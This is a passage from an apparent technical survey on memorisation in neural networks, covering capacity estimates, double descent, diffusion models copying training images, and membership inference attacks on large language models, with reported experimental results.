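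According to the law, leakage falls at much larger dataset sizes than the test-loss peak might suggest. At 3.6 bits of data per parameter, F1 is 0.99, and at ten times that amount it is still 0.82. (These are raw bits. Ordinary text contains less information than its raw size because a model can predict much of it from general patterns.) At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, x is about 312 and the predicted score exceeds 0.5 by less than 0.0001. Attacks on models trained on web-scale data therefore have a very weak signal on average.

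The law is a limited measure of privacy because it describes only one loss-based attack on the average passage. It does not bound the success of stronger attacks or the risk to the most exposed passages. F1 is also hard to interpret, since an attacker who always answers "member" scores 0.67 when half of the candidates are members. A score of 0.55 is informative only if the attacker's cutoff labels about half of the candidates as members. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.55 corresponds to a membership advantage of 0.10.

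### Networks that generalise with room to spare

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that networks can start to generalise on an arithmetic task without running out of room to memorise, though the results on text might suggest that running out of room is the cause.

One experiment trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime p, using half of all possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. For p = 113, there are 6,328 training pairs. Storing a random label from the network's vocabulary of 115 tokens takes 6.85 bits, so memorising all the training answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. When trained on random labels, the networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network would need at least about 55,000 parameters to memorise the answers this way.

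The smallest networks learned neither the training answers nor the test answers. Larger ones learned both at the same time. For several primes, some of these were slightly too small to memorise the training answers, so they must have found a more compact rule. Others had enough capacity to memorise all the training answers but still generalised immediately. Grokking in its usual sense, where test accuracy lags behind training accuracy, appeared only in still larger networks.

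Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long each network took to learn the division rule with how long it took to fit an equally large set of random labels. If the network learns the rule faster than it memorises, it generalises at once. If it memorises faster, it fits the training answers first and learns the rule later.

The time needed to memorise depended almost entirely on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

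memorisation time in epochs ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

That gives about 37 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of the capacity, 190 at a quarter and 3,100 at a half. The same data would fill a smaller fraction f of a larger network's capacity, so the larger network memorises faster. Its time to generalise also falls with size, but less steeply, so a large enough network memorises before it generalises.

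Across ten primes, the network sizes at which the two times crossed fell in almost exactly the same order as the sizes at which grokking began, but grokking began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. When extrapolated to larger primes, the fitted curves no longer crossed beyond p ≈ 168, which implied that no network would consistently grok there. Song and Ye still found five cases of grokking in total, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

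The results exclude the roughly one quarter of random-label runs that never reached 99% training accuracy, which probably makes memorisation look faster than it is when f is high. "Grokking" here means a delay that appears in all ten runs, even if it lasts only a few epochs. The formula describes these networks and settings, and Song and Ye say that it needs recalibrating for others.

These experiments did not include membership attacks, but by a theorem of Yeom and colleagues, an attacker who checks only whether an answer is correct has an advantage equal to the gap between training and test accuracy. That advantage is large while a grokking network has fitted its training answers but not yet learned the rule, and it falls almost to zero once the network generalises. A network that learns the rule at once never goes through the stage in which the advantage is large. On this task, spare capacity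 alone therefore does not determine leakage, and when training stops can greatly affect it.

### Why estimates of capacity differ

The figure of 0.785 bits per parameter is less than a quarter of the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured, although Song and Ye adapted their method. The training settings explain at least part of the difference:

- **Regularisation.** Song and Ye used a strong weight decay of 1.0 and randomly switched off 20% of the units in part of the network during training. Both make it harder to store arbitrary labels.
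- **Length of training.** They stopped after 5,000 epochs at most, or earlier if training loss stopped improving. For their largest random dataset this allowed about 95,000 steps of up to 512 examples. The random-string experiments used a million steps of 2,048, enough to show each of 5,100 strings about 400,000 times.
- **What counts.** Morris and colleagues counted every token of a 64-token string. Song and Ye counted one label per example, which the network had to look up from four random input tokens. Storing as many bits as one 704-bit string contains would take about 100 such labels, so the network must tell many more examples apart.
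- **Size.** The networks behind the lower estimate had only about 5,600 to 21,000 parameters. Between a quarter and two-fifths of these belonged to the tables that convert tokens to and from the network's internal numbers.

Song and Ye also scored networks differently. They subtracted bits for labels to which a network gave a probability below chance, and they scored the network at the end of training rather than at its best. No experiment has varied these settings one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

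Other estimates lie between the two. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even after the parameters are compressed to 8 bits each. That figure requires 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures it drops to 1 bit, as Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*

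*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the storage capacity of adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignores sequences that the adapter has only partly learned. On one smaller model, training reduced the average code length for unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, which shows that the adapter had learned what random text looks like. None of this counted as memorisation, because 840 bits is still above the 704 bits of a uniform code.

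| Study | Stored material | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token strings | 1 million steps | 3.5–3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts about people | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts about people | 100 exposures | 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences | Up to 16,000 steps | 2.00 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 epochs | 0.785 |

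Basareh and colleagues argue that all such figures underestimate how much transformers can store, because researchers train too briefly and try too few settings. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, such as "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times and searching extensively for the best training settings. The width needed to recall every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

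This apparently far greater capacity is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because the parameter count leaves out the embedding table. The table has one row for each entity and relation, so it grows with the set of facts. If the number of entities is proportional to the number of facts N, and the width to log N, the table has about N log N parameters. The facts also contain about N log N bits, so the ratio of bits to parameters stays constant.

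These experiments therefore measure how much a network stored under a particular training procedure, and no single capacity figure holds for every procedure. To predict where test loss will peak or how exposed the training data will be, a developer needs a capacity measured under similar training.

### Storing examples or storing features

Bits measure how much a network stores but not in what form. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied a model small enough to see the form directly. Its inputs have 10,000 features, each of which is zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical input has about ten active features. The model squeezes the input into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

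reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the input, W has two rows and 10,000 columns, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Wx is a pair of numbers, so drawing it as an arrow on a plane shows the model's internal arrangement.

When the training set was small, the arrows for the T training examples pointed to the corners of a regular polygon with T corners, while the directions of the underlying features looked disordered. The model had in effect treated every example as a feature. When the training set was large, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the rest. Individual examples did not have their own directions.

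To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of the plane each example occupies:

dimensionality of example i = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is the arrow for example i and ĥᵢ is the same arrow scaled to length 1. For T equal arrows in a regular polygon this is 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions for each example. The measured values followed 2/T for small training sets. The same formula applied to features was high for the five in the pentagon in large ones. Between these two arrangements the model was hard to interpret, and average test loss had a clear bump.

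The data contained no label noise, since the model's target was its own input. The unavoidable error came from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers, another case where information a model cannot represent acts like noise. The bump also appeared in models with more hidden dimensions, where, in some regions, more data or a larger model increased test loss. It was strongest with weak weight decay.

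Two outside researchers replicated the finding. Adam Jermyn saw the same three stages, but the network stopped storing examples in an orderly way at about 100 examples instead of 700, and features replaced examples at about 20,000 instead of 5,000. Test losses between those points were also far higher, and neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn found the bump with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions.

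Jermyn also tested what makes the model switch to features. The switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times, over a wide range of feature frequencies, though the pattern was less clean in models with more hidden dimensions. Stronger weight decay did not cause the switch at a smaller training set, as it should have if the model switched because weight decay left too little room for individual examples.

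This complicates the idea that generalisation starts when capacity runs out. In principle, the toy model could store any number of perpendicular examples of equal length if its parameters had unlimited precision. Generalisation here seems to depend on whether the features appear often enough, in different combinations, for the model to tell them apart. With real text, a larger dataset both takes up more capacity and repeats features in more combinations. The results of Morris and colleagues support the capacity explanation, because the peak moved to larger datasets as networks grew, but they do not rule out a role for repeated features.

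Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorisation naive and leave open whether it applies to real networks. It suggests why leakage might drop when a model switches from storing examples to storing features, since it then no longer stores most examples separately. An example that appears several times can be an exception. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, the model represented it with its own direction, in place of one of the five features.

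### Repeating a small part of the data

Much larger models show a similar competition. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained language models on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small pool of text that the model saw repeatedly. They varied the pool's size and the number of repeats together to keep the repeated share constant.

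Test loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, performing about as well as a model with 340 to 400 million parameters trained without repeated data. Repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny pool very many times did little harm. The peak came as training loss on the repeated text approached zero, so it resembles an interpolation threshold for that text alone. In some runs where repeated text made up 90% of training, test loss fell, rose and then fell again.

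Fewer repeats were enough to harm larger models. With 122 repeats, models of up to 100 million parameters were almost unaffected, and the damage was greatest in models with about a billion. With 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a billion-parameter model recovered to the performance of one 0.8 times its size.

Hernandez and colleagues use a rough calculation to explain why training can lead a model to memorise a repeated tenth of its data even though it then predicts the rest much less well. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated text perfectly but does only as well as the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly lower than 2.0. They suspect that the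 damage is greatest when the model is only just able to memorise the repeated text and has to use much of its capacity to do so.

The capacity estimates above can be used to check this explanation. The pool at the peak contains 100 million tokens, so memorising it at 2.0 nats (2.9 bits) per token takes about 290 million bits. That is only a tenth of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, but over a third at the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures. The lower capacity estimate fits the explanation better.

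Repeated training data harmed some abilities more than average test loss shows. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models a paragraph repeated 11 times. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, models trained with the most harmful number of repeats copied as poorly as normal models a third of their size, although their test loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. The repeated data also damaged induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Copying is a general skill that works on any text, so its decline suggests that memorising particular passages had displaced it.

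Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths matched to model size, which the original had not done. The peak remained, with test loss 1.0% to 4.2% above that of models trained without repeated data. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so even this small rise is equivalent to losing a lot of computation. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was equivalent to wasting a third of its training computation.

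The most damaging number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for one with 344 million. The fitted trend would give about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters, though that is far larger than the models used to fit it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found a related pattern when models repeat their whole dataset. The penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, and is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets.

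These newer results are harder to explain by a lack of storage. The worst pool for the 344-million-parameter model had about 4.5 million tokens. At the model's loss of about 3.0 nats per token, memorising that pool would take about 20 million bits, or 0.06 bits per parameter, far below any capacity in the table. The size of the worst pool also grew almost as the square of the parameter count, whereas capacity in bits grows only linearly with the parameter count.

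Chudnovsky and colleagues offer a statistical explanation instead. They reproduced the peak in a linear regression that is given only some of the relevant features, so the missing ones act as noise. Duplicating an example R times multiplies its weight in the sum of squared errors by R. When a few examples are copied very many times, the model fits them almost exactly, including their noise, but so few examples can distort the coefficients in only a few directions. When examples are copied only a few times, each has little more weight than the other data. The harm is greatest in between, when many examples each have enough weight for their noise to distort the coefficients.

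Repeated and unique text can be in different regimes within one model, which matters for privacy. A training loss near zero on the repeated pool would make its passages easy to identify as training data, even if the model has far too much unique text to memorise and looks safe on average. Neither study ran membership attacks, so estimates of this exposure have to come from measurements on trained language models. Fine-tuning may reduce it. Hernandez and colleagues found that models quickly forgot most of the repeated text when trained further on computer code, though the models' performance took several billion tokens to recover.

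## Diffusion models: where overfitting means copying the training set

A classifier can fit every training label exactly and still classify new images well. But a diffusion model, the type of network behind most image generators, would generate only copies of its training images if it reached the lowest possible training loss. It would then be useless for making new images and would expose all of its training data.

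### What a diffusion model learns

Training begins by corrupting images. At noise level t, each pixel of an image x shrinks slightly and gains random Gaussian noise ξ:

y = e^(−t) × x + √Δ × ξ, where Δ = 1 − e^(−2t)

The noise variance Δ is about 0.02 at t = 0.01 and almost 1 at t = 3, where little of the image remains. The network predicts the noise ξ from the noisy image y. This is a regression problem with the noise as the label, and the loss is the average squared error per pixel. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

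The score is the direction in which a small change to a noisy image y would raise its probability fastest. It equals minus the expected noise divided by √Δ, so the best possible prediction of the noise also gives the score. If the training images are faces, the score points towards images that look more like faces.

### Why a perfect fit reproduces the training images

The true score depends on every face that could occur, but the training loss depends only on the n faces in the training set. The function that minimises this loss is therefore the right one for a world that contains only those n images. In that world, the best guess at the clean image behind y is a weighted average of the training images x₁, …, xₙ, with weights proportional to

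exp(−|y − e^(−t)xᵢ|² / (2Δ))

Suppose the two training images are single pixels with brightness 1 and −1, and the noisy pixel has brightness 0.5. Ignoring the shrinkage, the best guess of the original brightness is 0.12 if the noise variance is 4, and 0.9999 if it is 0.1. As the noise falls, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight in the guess, so every generated image ends up as a copy of a training image. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that this happens unless n grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

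The same function predicts noise badly on new images because it treats any difference from the nearest training image as noise. If the mean squared difference per pixel between the two images is D, the squared error is about D/(e^(2t) − 1). With D = 0.1, the error is about 0.45 at t = 0.1 and 5 at t = 0.01, whereas always predicting zero noise gives an error of 1.

In benign overfitting, a regression model fits random label errors in ways that barely affect new predictions. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* that a diffusion model has almost no random error to absorb once it has learned its training images. A noisy copy of a training image identifies the original, and subtracting the original leaves exactly the noise the network should predict. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign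 Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that a diffusion model cannot both overfit and generalise well unless the training set grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### Copies from early image generators

Somepalli and colleagues showed in 2022 that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, could replicate training images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) searched for such copies systematically in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the model's training set of 160 million and generated 500 images from each caption. Different random starts normally give different images, so ten or more nearly identical results suggested that the model had memorised the image. The search recovered 94 training images by a strict measure of pixel distance, or 109 including near-copies that the researchers identified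 by eye.

Nasr and colleagues tested Imagen, a Google model with two billion parameters, on the 1,000 most duplicated images, and it reproduced 23 of them. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that occurred only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 unusual images it was tested on in the same way. Imagen was larger, but it had also trained for longer on less data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

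The researchers also trained 16 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10. About a million generated images included copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. They found the copies by comparing every generated image with the training set, which an outsider usually could not do. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes more generally that such demonstrations relied on extra information, such as captions or the training set itself. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) used far fewer computations to extract images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Removing duplicates from the training data did not fully prevent near-copies.

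Membership inference exposed many more images than copying did. On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack of Nasr and colleagues identified 71% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with under 20% for classifiers. During training, this share rose from 7% to nearly 100% as image quality improved, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the features of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, but a model that only copied its training set would also score well.

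### A test-loss peak that depends on the noise

Diffusion models usually train with fresh noise each time an image is used, so there is no fixed set of examples to fit exactly. To look for double descent, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) paired each of n images with m fixed noise samples and trained only on these nm pairs, as described in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. In ordinary training, m corresponds roughly to the number of epochs, which is about 2,000 in two standard procedures. With m = 1, the task is ordinary regression.

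They measured three losses:

| Loss | Images | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Training images | The m fixed samples |
| Empirical test loss | Training images | New |
| Test loss | New images | New |

The empirical test loss is low when the model is close to the score that copies the training set. Only the test loss measures generalisation.

For the theory, Urfin and colleagues used the random features model that Mei and Montanari studied, with one output for each of d pixels. Here p is the number of hidden units, so the model has p × d adjustable parameters. For Gaussian data at a low noise level, with m above 1 and almost no regularisation, the test loss goes through these stages as p grows:

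| Hidden units | Test loss |
|---|---|
| p below n | Falls to a minimum |
| p between n and nm | Rises, depending only on p/n |
| p = nm | Peaks |
| p above nm | Falls to a plateau higher than the earlier minimum |

The peak is at p = nm because the model then has just enough parameters, p × d, to satisfy the d conditions, one per pixel, for each of the nm pairs. The rise begins at a much smaller p, at p = n, whatever m is. With 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels, the rise would begin at about 2 million parameters. The peak would come at about 17 million parameters with m = 8 and about 4.2 billion with m = 2,000.

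Practical models can therefore be far below the peak and already overfit. The peak depends on frozen noise, so it disappears as m grows without limit. The harmful rise in test loss remains, which leaves a simple U-shaped curve. This fits the experiments in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026), which used fresh noise and showed no peak in test loss as model size varied.

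The harm from overfitting also depends on the noise level. In the theory, very large models without regularisation are the best choice at high noise levels, as in regression with benign overfitting. At low noise levels, which determine the fine detail of an image, their test error plateaus at a higher value.

Urfin and colleagues then trained U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in diffusion models, on 32-by-32-pixel greyscale face photographs from the CelebA dataset. The training sets had 512 to 8,192 images, and the networks ranged from 29 thousand to 240 million parameters. Each network trained for two million steps without explicit regularisation. As network size increased, test loss fell, rose to a peak, then settled on a plateau above its earlier minimum. The peak was near n × m × d parameters, and moved to larger networks as n or m increased.

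The researchers do not expect the peak to fall at this parameter count in general, because convolutional networks reuse their weights and the noisy copies of an image are closely related. The height of the peak also varied with n in the U-Nets but not in the theory. The networks were much smaller than commercial image generators and were trained on one dataset, so the experiments are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its exact position at larger scales.

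### How a preference for simple solutions leads to copying

Urfin and colleagues explain the plateau by splitting the error into bias and variance. Bias here is the distance between the true score and the average score that models learn from different training sets.

In the random features model, bias falls as p grows towards n, because larger models can represent the score better, but starts to rise again well before the peak. Variance is greatest at the peak and falls beyond it, as in ordinary regression, while bias keeps rising and levels off at a high value. With m = 1, bias falls throughout. In the U-Nets, variance also fell beyond the peak and bias was high in the largest networks, but bias also had a peak, which the theory does not predict.

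Adding parameters removes the bias that a small model has because it is too simple for the task. A large model's bias can't be removed this way because it comes from the training objective, which pushes the model towards the score of its particular training set. Averaged over training sets, that score differs from the true score.

The preference for smooth fits, which makes overfitting benign in regression by limiting the damage from noisy labels, brings a diffusion model closer to the copying score instead of the true one. The m noisy versions of a photograph form a cloud around it, and they all fit the simple rule that whatever differs from the photograph is noise. The rule also works for fresh noise on the same photograph, so the empirical test loss becomes very small in the largest models. But when the model generates images, the same rule pulls them towards the photograph.

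Being close to the copying score does not always mean generating copies. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analysed very wide networks in the lazy regime, where features stay fixed, with about as many training images as pixels. They found three phases of training:

1. The model learns the overall covariance of the data and generalises.
2. The training loss falls almost to zero because the model adds narrow corrections around the training images. Elsewhere, the learned score becomes that of pure noise.
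3. After much longer training, the model approaches the score that copies its training set.

In the second phase, generation almost never passes through the narrow corrections, so the outputs are poor but new. Accuracy can therefore fall long before the model starts copying. Membership inference could still work without copying, because an attacker who already holds a training image could add noise to it and find that the model's loss is unusually low. The phases may look different in practical generators, because lazy models in this setting can produce only a Gaussian approximation of the data.

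Prompts can make copying easier. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, studied models that generate an image to match a given condition, where each training image has its own condition. In their theory, the more information the condition contains about the image, the smaller the network at which memorisation begins. They also trained U-Nets to produce 32-by-32-pixel faces from smaller versions. Given an 8-by-8 version of a training face, the network copied the original. Given an 8-by-8 version of a new face, it produced a new image that matched the small version, but almost the same one every time. With 2-by-2 versions, the results varied for both training faces and new ones. A detailed caption might work like the 8-by-8 version, which would help to explain why attacks with known captions succeeded, but these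 experiments did not use text.

### Learning to generate before learning to copy

Developers stop training most diffusion models long before the training loss reaches its minimum. Bonnaire and colleagues measured what happens as training continues towards that minimum, using fresh noise and training sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale CelebA photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

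With a U-Net of four million parameters, image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of training set size. Copies first appeared after about 300 × n steps, where n is the number of training images. That is roughly 310,000 steps for 1,024 images and about 2.5 million for 8,192. A network trained on 1,024 images produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its images were copies at 1.62 million. More data therefore lengthens the period in which a developer can stop training and get good new images.

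Among networks with one to 16 million parameters, the times to reach both stages were inversely proportional to width, so the ratio between them depended only on n. By the figures above, the two times coincide at roughly 330 training images. With fewer images, copying begins before image quality peaks.

Larger datasets delay copying even when each image appears as often as it would in a smaller dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues used every image at every training step, for datasets of 128 to 512 images, and copying still began later in proportion to n. Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions first, and that the copying score has a smooth part, which is close to the true score, and sharp details that depend on the particular training images.

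In their random features model, the learning speeds fall into two separate groups, much like the fast and slow directions that Heckel and Yilmaz used to explain double descent over epochs. But in the diffusion model, the slower learning fits the training images themselves, so it raises the test loss instead of lowering it.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) independently found in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* that diffusion models generalise before they memorise, and they recommend a stopping time that increases with dataset size. Marion and Wu confirmed the linear delay on CIFAR-10 subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 images. Larger networks, up to 201 million parameters, began to copy sooner but produced better images before copying began.

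Marion and Wu say that large practical models do not memorise because copying a huge dataset would take longer than anyone trains, and they consider the question largely settled. This explanation is plausible for a typical image but less so for duplicates, which have more weight in the training loss. A model might therefore copy duplicates much earlier than other images. This would fit the extraction results from Stable Diffusion, but these studies of training time did not vary duplication.

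Stopping training before copies appear does not guarantee privacy either. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the training and test losses separated some time before the first copies appeared, and that separation is enough for a loss-threshold attack. The likelihood-ratio attack identified 71% of members from CIFAR-10 models whose training had been stopped early, at their best FID.

### Large models with regularisation

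Diffusion models can still benefit from being large if they are well regularised. In the random features theory of Urfin and colleagues, choosing the best ridge penalty for each size removes both the peak and the plateau, and test loss falls steadily as p grows. At low noise levels with m above 1, the best penalty λ increases in proportion to p. A large, well-regularised model then has a lower test loss than an unregularised model of any size.

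Early stopping had a similar effect in the U-Nets. When the researchers stopped each network at its lowest test loss, that loss fell steadily as the number of parameters increased. Large networks stopped early always did better than fully trained smaller ones. With early stopping, training on more noise samples per image also lowered the test loss, though there was little further improvement beyond m = 16. Training on many noise samples is harmful when a large model is trained until it fits them exactly.

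The comparison is less clear for image quality, because the FID of the early-stopped networks still rose and fell as they became larger. In one network with 1.8 million parameters, FID improved throughout training, while test loss reached its minimum and then rose. Fewer than 0.1% of this network's images were copies, so copying does not explain the improvement. Urfin and colleagues suspect that stopping each network at its best FID would remove the rise and fall with size.

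FID is a risky guide to when to stop training. In Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 experiments, FID fell, rose and fell again during training, whether they compared the generated images with training or test images. The second fall continued as the network went from generating new images to copying training images. They could not explain this pattern and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. A developer who relies on FID could therefore mistake copying for better generation, but a rising loss on held-out images would be a warning sign.

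## Membership inference and extraction on large language models

Developers usually train large language models on trillions of tokens for about one pass, so the models never come close to fitting their training text exactly. Later updates also partly overwrite what a model learned from each passage. For such models, the capacity law of Morris and colleagues predicts that a loss-based attack will do almost no better than guessing on the average passage. Tests largely confirm this for pretraining, but leakage returns when developers fine-tune on small datasets, and a few models can reproduce whole books.

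### Early attacks and flawed comparisons

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a membership advantage of 0.29, and an AUC of 0.55 to an advantage of 0.07.

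On passages from the whole collection, the loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.513 against the largest model. The best attack reached 0.558. It allowed for how hard a passage is to predict by subtracting the passage's loss under a different language model from its loss under the target model. The same attack reached 0.511 against the smallest model, so larger models leaked slightly more. In separate tests on seven sources of text, only code gave an AUC above 0.6.

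Duan and colleagues point to two causes. One is that the models trained on a very large amount of data and passed over it only once. For most of the models, attacks on copies saved during training worked best a few thousand steps in, when the models had seen little text for their size, and then gradually got worse. In another family of models, which had trained for several passes, attacks worked better as the number of passes increased.

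Membership inference also performs poorly because members and non-members overlap. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also occur in the training data, and for code the average is 77%. Keeping only non-members with at most 20% overlap raised the AUC of the loss attack on Wikipedia from 0.516 to 0.666 for the same model.

This sensitivity to the choice of non-members undermines some earlier results. Several studies had reported AUCs above 0.7 using members written before the model's training cutoff and non-members written after it. Duan and colleagues imitated this design by comparing Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The best AUC against the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Newer articles contain new names and topics, so an attack can separate the two groups without detecting membership.

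Testing only for exact membership may also be too narrow. The researchers took a set of training passages and replaced one token in each with a random one. A cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members as members flagged fewer than 1% of the altered passages, though nearly all of their content had been in the training data.

### Strong attacks on models trained for one pass

The attacks may have performed poorly only because they were weak, since none of them used reference models trained with and without each passage. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore trained more than 4,000 models on parts of C4, a public collection of web text. They ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models per target. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC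 by only 0.2%.

In the main experiment, each model trained for one pass on the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

A strong attack thus finds a signal where the capacity law, fitted to a loss-based attack, predicts almost none. But the signal is modest and does not grow steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results at every size because they increased the amount of data with model size, and they could not fully explain the variation.

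Model size had a clearer effect when the data stayed the same. The researchers trained models of ten sizes on about 8.3 million passages each, and the attack found more members in larger models at every false positive rate they examined. Together with the first experiment, this suggests that the amount of data per parameter matters more than the number of parameters alone.

However, more data did not always reduce leakage. For a model with 140 million parameters trained for one pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million passages and was below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger datasets. The AUC was probably low for small datasets because training was too short for the model to learn much. One pass over 50,000 passages in batches of 128 takes only about 390 steps.

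Repeated passes over the training data had the largest effect on the attack's success. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total number of tokens. For the 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 passages, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the attack was almost perfect after 13. With 7 million passages, the AUC rose more slowly, from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. At very low false positive rates, however, the attack sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

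The attack's verdicts on individual passages were unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of 16.8 million passages and attacked each model using the others as references. For every passage, they calculated the probability that the attack would correctly recognise it as a member, which averaged 0.543. For a typical passage, this probability varied between target models with a standard deviation of 0.143, so a different random seed could easily reverse the verdict. High confidence helped only a little, as 713 of the 1,000 passages that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training set were actually in it.

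### What a single exposure leaves behind

To measure the effect of one exposure directly, researchers need the same model trained with and without a document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to this with OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and saved copies. They reran a late 50-billion-token stage of its training, replacing 0.135% of the text with documents of their own. Beforehand, they had matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, and chosen at random which document of each pair to insert. The institute's original run used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, so it served as the version without the inserted documents.

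The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and the inserted one appeared once. The inserted document's log-probability rose by an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's, and rose more in 85% of pairs. Yet an attacker who could compare the two runs would identify only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If one candidate in 500 is a member, more than 99% of the documents that attacker labels as members are not members.

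The effect is consistent but small compared with the differences between documents. It is 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs, so a single pair is weak evidence. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0086, well below the size of the effect. The researchers calculate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that someone trained on a collection, at the 5% significance level. The result also depends on what the attacker can compare the model with.

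| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The original run, without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Another run on the original data, in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Without a comparison model, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.519 and the best alternative had an AUC of 0.566. These scores agree with the near-random results on Pythia and show that an attack can fail even when training has left a trace.

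Some kinds of document were much easier to detect than others. With a separate cutoff for each kind, the attack that used the original run detected 52% of short posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The average effect per token was similar for both, but the papers' scores varied more, perhaps partly because papers made up 90% of the inserted text and training on so many of them shifted the model's predictions for other papers unevenly.

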